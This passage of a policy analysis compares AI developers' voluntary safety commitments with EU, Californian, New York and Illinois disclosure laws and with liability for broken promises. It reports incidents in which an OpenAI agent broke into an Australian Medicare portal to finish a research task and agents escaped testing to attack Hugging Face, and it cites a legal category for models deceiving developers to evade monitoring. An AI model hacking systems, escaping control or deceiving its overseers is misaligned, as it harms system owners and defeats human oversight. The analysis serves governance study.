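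Anthropic's change is the best documented. Its February 2026 framework no longer commits it to stop developing a model when safety measures are inadequate. Zhang and colleagues report that the company justified this by citing collective action problems, meaning roughly that one developer gains little safety by stopping if its competitors continue. According to METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic had issued four more versions by November. Anyone checking whether the company followed its policy therefore has to find out which version applied at the time.

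The Seoul commitments allow changes that a company explains publicly, and Anthropic gave a reason for its change. But the promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks stay too high has no exception for a developer whose competitors are catching up. A company cannot amend the Seoul commitments by rewriting its own framework. It would break that promise only by developing or deploying such a model, and none of this evidence shows that a company has done so.

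Private exchanges between companies are even harder to assess. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to tell one another about security flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that its members had "successfully shared" such information. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum did not disclose which companies had shared what. Such sharing may well satisfy the Seoul promise to "work toward information sharing", but the public's only evidence of it is the Forum's own statement.

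### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, broke into an Australian government website. The Australian parliament later received almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident, which give a rare view of how a leading developer informs a government when something goes wrong.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses those documents to reconstruct the events. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending, and ran it without the safeguards of its public models. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one agency's site and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. There it ran its own commands on the server and read internal files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

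OpenAI did not notice the breach at the time. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, after a review of past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after learning of it.

OpenAI told reporters that it spent the time between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Some checking was reasonable, since its staff had a vast number of runs to examine and a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But while OpenAI investigated, anyone else who found the flaw could have exploited it. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, conceded at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits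 Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also objected to how OpenAI sent its warning. The company used an email address that Services Australia had set up for the public to report security flaws, and its email did explain that a model had read internal files. But OpenAI was reporting a break-in by its own system, which is more serious than an outsider's tip. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, and it took nine days for the news to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute. Calling the institute directly would probably have been much faster.

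#### What OpenAI had promised

None of OpenAI's international promises clearly required it to tell Australia sooner. The Seoul text mentions only home governments as recipients of sensitive information, which for OpenAI means the United States. The Hiroshima code, under which OpenAI had filed a report, covers incidents more broadly but sets no deadline. OpenAI had also promised in its White House commitments to share information on risks with governments, but that promise had no deadline either.

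OpenAI had no stricter rule of its own. When the Future of Life Institute asked about notifying governments, the company said it had no written requirement to notify any external body. So although its Australian email was late by ordinary standards of courtesy and security, it is hard to name an international promise that the delay broke.

The Paris Call came two months after the email, and would have made only a limited difference had it come earlier. Its most relevant part, OpenAI's promise to disclose "known risks", also has no deadline. The promise is relevant because after 12 August the company knew that one of its agents would hack a government website to complete an ordinary research task.

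OpenAI later apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for its handling of the breach. Kwon told the hearing that the company would now notify affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting. In November the government accepted a recommendation that officials consider deadlines for reporting such incidents, but this did not yet create a duty, as EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out.

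One incident cannot show how often developers report late. It may make OpenAI look worse than its competitors, because the company searched its old records and told the agency what it found. A developer that had not searched its records would have had nothing to report, and nobody would have criticised it for the delay.

### Whether the declarations caused the disclosure

Most leading developers now publish a safety framework and report on their models' capabilities. The Seoul commitments can hardly have started this practice at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, though they may have helped to sustain it. Anthropic and OpenAI had published their frameworks months before the Seoul summit, and Google published its own in the same month as the summit.

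The best evidence of an effect is that at least some of the other nine companies with a framework, including Microsoft and Amazon, published theirs only as the deadline approached. METR's count then stayed at twelve for the rest of 2025, roughly as one would expect if the deadline had pushed the willing companies to act. The other eight companies had made the same promise, but the deadline evidently did not push them to act.

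Comparing signatories with non-signatories gives only weak evidence about whether signing leads developers to publish a framework. Of the nine developers in the AI Safety Index, seven had signed at Seoul, and five of those had published a framework. The two that had not signed, DeepSeek and Alibaba, had not published one either. But both are Chinese, and none of the three Chinese companies that did sign had published a framework by December 2025. A developer's home country would therefore explain the pattern about as well as its signature. Separating the two explanations would require a leading American or European developer that had refused to sign, and the index does not include one.

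Chinese developers have also made promises at home. Zhang and colleagues report that 17 of them, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed national safety commitments in December 2024 and pledged to assess their models before release. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for hacking and self-replication without publishing the results. A survey of 13 Chinese developers found that only three had published results from risk evaluations. A company may therefore do much of the safety work a declaration asks for but disclose very little of it.

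Signing may also reflect good behaviour more than cause it. In the White House study, the companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better. They could not tell whether any company had changed its conduct because it signed, and recommended that companies publish what they did differently. Internal emails or dated drafts could show whether signing changed a particular company's conduct, but public documents rarely can.

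Binding rules have made the effect of declarations even harder to isolate since 2025. The European Union's obligations for developers of general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and California's transparency law took effect on 1 January 2026. Twelve companies had published frameworks before either date, so neither law can have compelled them to, although some may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, which was adopted in 2024. The laws may explain later improvements, however. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Anthropic's procedure for reporting serious incidents to the authorities refers to the deadlines in those laws, so reports filed under it would be poor evidence that a declaration had worked.

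## Laws that require what the declarations ask for

California's attorney general can now sue a large developer that releases a frontier model without publishing a summary of its risk tests, whether or not the company made any commitments at Seoul. The European Commission has been able to fine developers for disclosure failures since August 2026, and laws in New York and Illinois take effect in January 2027. These laws address many of the same subjects as the declarations, but they differ from the declarations and from one another in how much developers must disclose to the public and which incidents they must report.

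### The European Union

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates "providers" of general-purpose models, who are usually the developers. Under Article 53, which has applied since 2 August 2025, a provider must give different information to three audiences. It must keep technical documentation, including test results, and provide it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. It must also publish a summary of the content it used for training. A provider therefore has to tell a firm that builds hospital software on its model about the model's limitations, but it doesn't have to tell the hospital's patients about them.

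Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", roughly those capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the Union. The act presumes such risk if training the model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that it will. Developers plan training runs well ahead, so the Commission may learn of a model long before the public does.

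The provider of such a model must test it, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. But Article 55 does not require publication, so a provider could comply without ever telling the public how the model did in a test of hacking or biological weapons.

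A provider cannot use trade secrecy as a reason to withhold information from the AI Office, though the officials who receive it must keep it confidential. The main gap is that the act mostly does not apply to models a developer uses only for its own internal work, unless that work affects people's rights or is essential to a service the developer sells.

#### The code of practice

Independent experts drafted the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Its safety and security chapter is for models with systemic risk. Companies choose whether to sign the code, as they did with the commitments at Seoul, but the code explains how to meet existing legal duties.

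Signatories send the AI Office a safety framework within five business days of finalising it. They also send a model report by the day the model goes on the market. The report describes the test results and safeguards, and explains why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. The AI Office can allow up to 15 more business days for the model report if the company is acting in good faith and supplies an interim report. Signatories send both documents unredacted unless national security law requires redactions.

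The code also replaces "without undue delay" with specific deadlines for a first incident report. A signatory has two days after learning that its model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment.

The public gets much less. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only as far as needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they can remove commercially sensitive details. They need not publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one they have already assessed.

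#### Developers that do not sign

Meta declined to sign the code in 2025, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Refusing to sign does not exempt a company from Articles 53 and 55. The company has to show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, and it can expect more requests for information. The two-day deadline and the public summaries do not apply to it directly, although officials would probably compare its conduct with the code when deciding whether a delay was "undue".

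Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, examine models, and restrict them or withdraw them from the market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers to a request. Providers have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply.

### California

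California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European threshold, according to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Most of the duties apply to "large" developers, whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

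A large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report, or a model card containing the same information, that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

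These rules would have changed the dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro. California law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, so Google could not have avoided disclosure just by calling the release "experimental". The law excludes releases whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model. Google did want feedback, but it would have struggled to argue that a release to all its free users was mainly a test. If the model was above the computing threshold, Google would have had to publish its risk results on the day of release rather than in a later model card.

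SB 53 also covers models that nobody outside the company can use. A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public has no right to see these summaries.

#### Which risks and incidents count

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". If a criminal uses a model to write attack code but directs the attack himself,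 the incident does not clearly fit this list, even if the attack shuts down a power grid.

Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But most types of incident count only if someone has already died or been injured, or a catastrophe has occurred. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

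The break-in at Australia's Medicare portal would probably not have qualified, because there is no report that OpenAI's agent injured anyone or deceived the company's staff. The theft of a model's weights does not count either, unless it leads to death or bodily injury. SB 53's whistleblower provisions use a broader definition of an incident that includes weight theft causing property damage, but the main protections cover only staff responsible for handling the risk of such incidents.

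#### Secrecy, false statements and penalties

A developer may redact published documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer could face a penalty for announcing that its model posed no serious risk when its tests had shown otherwise.

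Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, including when a large developer fails to follow its own framework. This makes some voluntary promises legally enforceable. If a developer's framework commits it to having an outside laboratory test every model for cyber risks, it violates the statute if it skips that testing for even one model, although SB 53 does not require outside testing. A cautious lawyer may therefore advise the company to promise less.

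Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report incidents too, but the penalty provision applies only to large ones.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, after amendments that brought it closer to California's law (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The two laws have the same thresholds, the same definition of an incident and almost the same list of contents for a framework and a transparency report (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The final version dropped proposals for third-party audits and whistleblower protections and reduced the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

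New York sets a stricter reporting deadline. A developer must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. It therefore cannot delay the deadline by continuing to investigate once the facts are fairly clear, whereas a developer in California might argue that it had not yet "discovered" the incident. New York also requires the framework to describe the company's approach "in detail", a phrase SB 53 does not contain.

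Under New York's RAISE Act, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the developer's addresses, contacts and major owners, but not what the model can do. The state has opened the filing portal, and its attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Smaller frontier developers must also provide the basic transparency report and incident reports, although The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the law as applying to companies with over $500 million in revenue.

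DIGIT, the New York office that administers the act, can make rules and consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could use this power to require a public account after an incident, which neither state's statute does now.

#### Outside audits in Illinois

Governor J.B. Pritzker signed Illinois' SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin a year later. It has the same 72-hour limit as New York's law and a similar disclosure statement. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have created a national standard in practice, because developers release their models nationwide. That is reasonable for public reports, since a company is unlikely to publish different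 versions for different states.

From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the rules on frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. The developer may not use an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and it may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor can read unredacted documents, though the developer may insist that this happen on its premises and that the auditor take no copies.

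The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. It sends the same redacted copy to the state. Officials who ask for access may also see only a redacted version, so the auditor will sometimes know more than the regulator. Even so, the audit requirement is a considerable change from the Hiroshima questionnaire, where OECD staff do not check the answers for accuracy.

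### Whether federal law will override the states

Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by early December 2026, so the state statutes remain in force. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, describes a continuing argument over whether Congress should replace them (federal pre-emption). California's legislators anticipated this and wrote SB 53 so that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

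The Trump administration has tried to weaken state regulation without a statute. In December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to act, arguing that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that neither the president nor the commission has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). EPIC is right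 that an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the task force can ask a court to strike one down. A suit over Colorado's AI Act produced no ruling because the state rewrote the law first.

The main bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July. Its section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Those are the three main subjects of the state laws. An earlier draft by the same two lawmakers would have combined a three-year freeze on state laws with federal requirements for published frameworks, test results at release and audits every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle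 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (June 2026).

Trahan proposed a different approach on 19 November, after Democrats had won both chambers of Congress. Her revised bill would set a minimum standard, overriding weaker state laws but leaving more protective ones in force. A federal deadline of ten days would override California's 15-day deadline but not New York's 72-hour one. It would be harder to compare a state law that required public summaries with a federal law that required fuller but confidential reports. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

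The new Democratic majority would also be too small to pass the bill over a presidential veto. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats, but an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes. The state laws will probably still be the main American source of disclosure duties when New York's takes effect in January.

### South Korea and the United Kingdom

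The hosts of the first two AI summits have taken different approaches. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. If a company's system passes a computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations and meets further conditions set by the government, the company must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life, maintain a process for responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the science ministry. It does not have to publish them. A separate rule requires companies to tell users when a service relies on generative AI, but not to disclose dangerous capabilities.

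The Korean penalties are small, with a maximum fine of 30 million won, about $20,000. A company that failed to submit safety results would generally be fined only after disobeying a corrective order. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines. The act does not cover systems that serve only national defence or security.

The United Kingdom still has no frontier AI statute. The Labour government announced in July 2024 that it would seek to place legal requirements on developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has not enacted any. The government's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with developers, so it cannot require them to hand over a model or a test report. General laws still apply, such as the duty to notify the data protection regulator of some personal data breaches within 72 hours, but that duty concerns the data rather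 than the model.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main developers covered | Providers of models above 10²⁵ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Systems above 10²⁶ operations that meet further conditions |
| What the public sees | Training-content summary; code signatories add risk summaries where needed | Framework; risk results at release | Same as California | Same, plus a redacted audit report | No risk results |
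| What authorities receive | Notification, documentation, model reports under the code | Summaries of internal-use risk | Same, plus a disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report | Results of risk management |
| Usual incident deadline | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | No fixed period in the act |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won |
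| In force | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | January 2026, with a grace period for fines |

### Which Seoul promises became duties

Most of the Seoul commitments have some counterpart in these laws, but legislators rarely adopted one whole.

| Seoul promise | European law | State laws in the US | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
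| Publish a safety framework | Code signatories send it to the AI Office and may publish only a summary | Large developers publish it | Carried over in the US, narrowed in the EU |
| Explain changes publicly | Code signatories send updates to the AI Office | New version and reasons within 30 days | Carried over in the US with a deadline |
| Report capabilities, limitations and suitable uses | To the AI Office on request, and to business customers | Intended uses, restrictions and catastrophic-risk results | Narrowed |
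| I: assess risks before deployment | Article 55 requires testing | Developers must follow the process in their own frameworks | Carried over, less directly in the US |
| II: set thresholds | Code signatories define risk levels | Frameworks describe thresholds | Carried over, but companies still choose them |
| IV: do not deploy if risks stay too high | Code signatories agree to this, and the Commission can restrict a model | No general ban | Left out in the US |
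| VII: share more with the home government | The AI Office receives it | State agencies receive part of it | Carried over with different recipients |
| VIII: explain the role of outsiders | Part of the model report | Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Narrowed |
| Work toward sharing information | No general duty to tell other developers | No general duty to tell other developers | Mostly left out |

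The American laws narrowed the promise to report capabilities and limitations publicly more than any other. California requires a large developer to summarise results only for catastrophic risks. If a model often gives dangerous medical advice to one patient at a time, the developer does not have to mention this in its transparency report, because no single incident would harm more than 50 people.

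California's SB 53 omits Clause VII's test of weighing commercial secrecy against the benefit to society, so a developer can redact a trade secret even if the public would benefit greatly from knowing it. But SB 53 also requires that redactions be "necessary" and that the company explain them. It is therefore harder than under Clause VII to withhold information for a weak reason, but easier to withhold a genuine secret of great public importance.

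Lawmakers also turned clause VIII into a requirement that is easier to check. A company must now disclose, by the day of release, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, so it could not wait five months as Google did. However, it does not have to name the evaluators or explain whether governments or civil society helped judge its framework.

In the United States, the clause that directly addressed withholding a dangerous model had the least success. New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that prohibited releasing a model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text has no such ban. A developer could truthfully report that its model was extremely dangerous and release it the same day without breaching the disclosure rules. But if the developer's own framework committed it to stop, the release would violate the duty to follow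 that framework.

### Whether the declarations were the source

Similar content does not prove that legislators took the ideas from Seoul, because governments and companies had been discussing thresholds, safety frameworks and outside testing for months before the summit.

The documented source of SB 53 is a report by a California expert group, which the governor convened after vetoing a stricter bill in 2024. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee wrote in its analysis that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) also traces key elements of the law to that group. New York then amended its act to resemble California's, and Morrison Foerster describes the Illinois law as based largely on the other two.

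Borrowing among the states also shows in details that two drafters are unlikely to have invented separately. In both New York and Illinois, a privately held developer must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, while a publicly traded developer must list only owners of at least 50%. No detail this distinctive connects the state laws to Seoul.

The Seoul commitments may still have contributed indirectly by adding to the published frameworks that California's legislators cited as industry practice, though the legislators might have had enough examples to cite without the summit. Proving that Seoul was a source would require a drafting note, testimony from a sponsor or copied wording, like the Hiroshima phrases in the European act's recital.

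### A release in California and the EU

The developer in the earlier example is based in California, and its model found 30 unknown flaws in 200 widely used programs and wrote working attacks for eight. The developer signed the Paris Call and the European code, earns well over $500 million a year, and used more than 10²⁶ operations to train the model. On 14 December 2026, it releases the model in California and the EU with safeguards against hacking requests.

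#### What it must disclose

The Commission should already know that the model exists, because the developer had to notify it within two weeks of learning that training would pass 10²⁵ operations. By 14 December the AI Office should also have the model report, or an interim one, with the results of the cyber tests and the developer's argument that its safeguards are good enough. The developer must also give European firms that build on the model information on its capabilities and limitations.

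The developer must publish a summary of its training content. Under the code, it should also publish a summary of the model report, including a general description of the cyber results, because the model is clearly more dangerous than its predecessors. It can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards.

In California, the transparency report is due the same day. It must summarise the company's catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and disclose how much outsiders were involved in them. If the company had assessed risks from using the model internally before release, it also had to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary on its regular schedule.

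Leaving the eight attacks out of the Californian report would be risky. The company might argue that they don't belong there because its testers asked for them, so they show that the model can help a human attacker, while the statute covers cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. The text gives this argument some support, but a model that can find a flaw and write the attack by itself may need little more to carry it out. Under the company's own framework, the result probably crosses a cyber threshold. Reporting no serious cyber risk might also violate the ban on misleading statements. The company should publish at least that the model crossed the threshold and what safeguards the company applied.

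SB 53 requires a summary of results but does not specify figures. A developer has to include "eight of 200" only if leaving it out would make the summary misleading.

#### What it has only promised

Under the Paris Call, the developer promised to disclose known risks, regardless of how many deaths they could cause. If its tests showed that the model helps small-time criminals break into shops' payment systems, the promise would cover that risk even though SB 53 does not. The developer also agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation findings.

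A US developer that also signed the Seoul commitments promised to share more detailed information with trusted actors, including its home government, as appropriate. It has no comparable legal duty to the US government under these laws. The EU's AI Office will have the unredacted model report, while the US government may have only what the developer chose to send.

#### What no text requires

None of these AI laws or declarations specifically requires the developer to tell the makers of the 200 programs about the flaws. Most responsible companies would tell them anyway, and this is probably the most useful disclosure, because only the makers can fix their programs. The developer also has no general duty to warn other developers, hospitals that run the programs, or governments outside the EU before the release.

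#### If the model later causes harm

Suppose a customer's agent running on a developer's model breaks into a French hospital's network and permanently destroys the system that manages its wards. Staff move the patients safely. If this counts as a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the developer must file its first report with the AI Office within two days of learning that its model was involved. It probably doesn't have to report the incident to California, because nobody was injured and the damage is far below $1 billion.

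If a patient had been injured because the developer and the customer had lost control of the agent, the developer would have to report the incident to California within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident happened in January, the developer would also have to report it to New York and Illinois within 72 hours. France, where the hospital is located, would first learn of the incident through EU authorities in Brussels, because the state laws don't require the developer to report to France.

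## Liability for breaking a voluntary promise

Suppose the Californian developer never discloses that its model helps small-time criminals break into shops' payment systems. SB 53 doesn't cover that risk, so the company has broken only its promise under the Paris Call. Its customers, its investors and the shops might still be able to sue under general laws on deception, investment, negligence and contract. Depending on the law, they must show not only that the company signed the Call but also that it misled someone, caused damage through carelessness or intended to make a contract.

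### Misleading American consumers

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a company's statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices about a product. The commission does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive.

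The closest precedent concerns Google Buzz, a social network that Google launched inside Gmail in 2010. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Google enrolled some users in parts of Buzz after they had declined to join. It also alleged that Google falsely claimed to follow the principles of the US-EU Safe Harbor Framework, a voluntary programme for moving personal data out of Europe. Companies in the programme certified each year that they complied, but Google had allegedly used email data for a new purpose without giving people notice and a choice. Google settled in 2011 and accepted outside privacy audits every two years for 20 years.

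According to the law firm Hunton's *Google Settles FTC Deceptive Privacy Practice Charges Regarding Google Buzz*, earlier Safe Harbor cases involved companies that still claimed membership after their certification had lapsed. In the Buzz case, the FTC instead accused Google, a member, of not doing what it had promised. A year later Google paid $22.5 million to settle charges that it had violated the Buzz order by misleading users of Apple's Safari browser. One charge relied on Google's membership of an advertising group whose code required members to disclose how they collected data. The FTC has therefore already treated breaking a voluntary disclosure code as possible deception, but both cases settled and no judge tested the theory.

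A signature at Seoul is further removed from consumers than an annual certification. The FTC would have a better case if a developer told customers that it was meeting its Seoul commitments when it was not. Google made a similar claim to TIME during the Gemini dispute. Speaking to a journalist rather than a customer may not protect a company. In Kasky v. Nike (2002), the California Supreme Court allowed a suit under state law over Nike's public statements, including press releases, about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike settled before trial.

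Materiality is the weakest premise. Most people choose a chatbot for its price and quality, and few have heard of clause VIII. The FTC presumes that an express claim is material, but a company can try to rebut this with evidence of what customers care about. Even if the FTC succeeded, it usually could not fine the company for a first deceptive claim. It could obtain an order and seek penalties if the company violated that order, as the FTC did with Google.

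### The FTC inquiry and the state lawsuits

A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, over allegations of unfair or deceptive acts, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). By mid-October the agency had subpoenaed both companies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that it sought documents on security incidents and safeguards, and some marketing materials. The marketing materials matter because a deception case involves comparing what a company told customers with what it did. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) noted that the commission had not said whether it had found any violation.

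States have gone further under their own consumer laws. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts ChatGPT's alleged harms with the company's statements, including its statement that safety is "core to our mission". The state also claims negligence and fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction.

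Florida brought no federal claims and cited federal statutes only to show the public policy and standards behind its state claims. A state could cite the Seoul commitments in the same way, as evidence of the care that developers considered reasonable. It would then not have to argue that the commitments were binding.

On 14 October eight more states sued OpenAI separately, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety and exposed children to harm (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, 2026). FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* describes a similar suit by Texas. These cases mainly concern users' conversations with a chatbot, so we can learn little from them about promises to disclose the dangers of frontier models.

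California's suit of 16 November is more relevant. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July, however, its agents escaped and attacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. OpenAI allegedly broke its own internal policies and told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. The state also accuses the company of refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew of.

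California is suing OpenAI under public nuisance law and its Unfair Competition Law, the statute at issue in the Nike case. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major laboratory had identified, and that the company had published technical and independent reports (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026)). No court had ruled on the claims when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) covered the filing.

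The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. The total would be small for OpenAI unless the court found very many violations, which it could. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson. The penalties were that large because the trial judge had counted each piece of misleading marketing material as a separate violation.

These suits show that a developer's voluntary safety statements can lead to litigation, but none of the reported claims relies on a signature at Seoul or in Paris. OpenAI's statements about monitoring and isolated test environments gave California a stronger basis for a claim, because they described what OpenAI was supposedly doing, and a court can compare them with the company's records.

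Private claimants have a harder time under the same law because they must have lost money or property. LASST, a legal advocacy group that sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, says it qualifies because it spent staff time and resources on the incident. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, the suit relies on California's anti-hacking law and a claim of unfairness, so LASST does not need to prove a broken promise.

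### The firm-and-verifiable test in Europe

EU law deals with broken codes of conduct more directly. The relevant rule is Article 6(2)(b) of the European Union's *Directive 2005/29/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2005), usually called the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive. A company misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment in a code by which it has undertaken to be bound, provided that:

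- the commitment "is not aspirational but is firm and is capable of being verified";
- the company indicates in a commercial practice that the code binds it;
- the average consumer is likely to make a different decision about the product as a result.

The European Union defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, on how traders who agree to be bound by it will behave in a particular practice or sector. The Seoul commitments fit this definition fairly well. Being voluntary does not exclude them, because the definition covers only rules that the law does not impose. The Paris Call is less clearly a code because much of it concerns governments, although developers made promises in it about their own conduct.

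Clause VIII passes the test most easily, because anyone can check whether a developer has given the promised explanation of how outsiders were involved. A late explanation would be harder to challenge than a missing one.

Clause VII passes only in part. An authority could easily verify that a company had published nothing. If the company had published some information and withheld the rest, the authority would have to judge whether the risk or commercial harm justified withholding it. The wording on sharing more with trusted actors is too vague to pass.

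The Paris Call's disclosure clause is firm if its closing qualifiers apply only to evaluation. It also seems verifiable, because an authority could compare the published risks with the company's test records, and the directive does not require consumers to be able to check the commitment. The company could still argue that the promise is too vague, since the signatories did not say how serious a risk must be before developers have to disclose it. A court could reasonably find the promise firm enough to cover a grave risk the company had recorded, but not every minor one.

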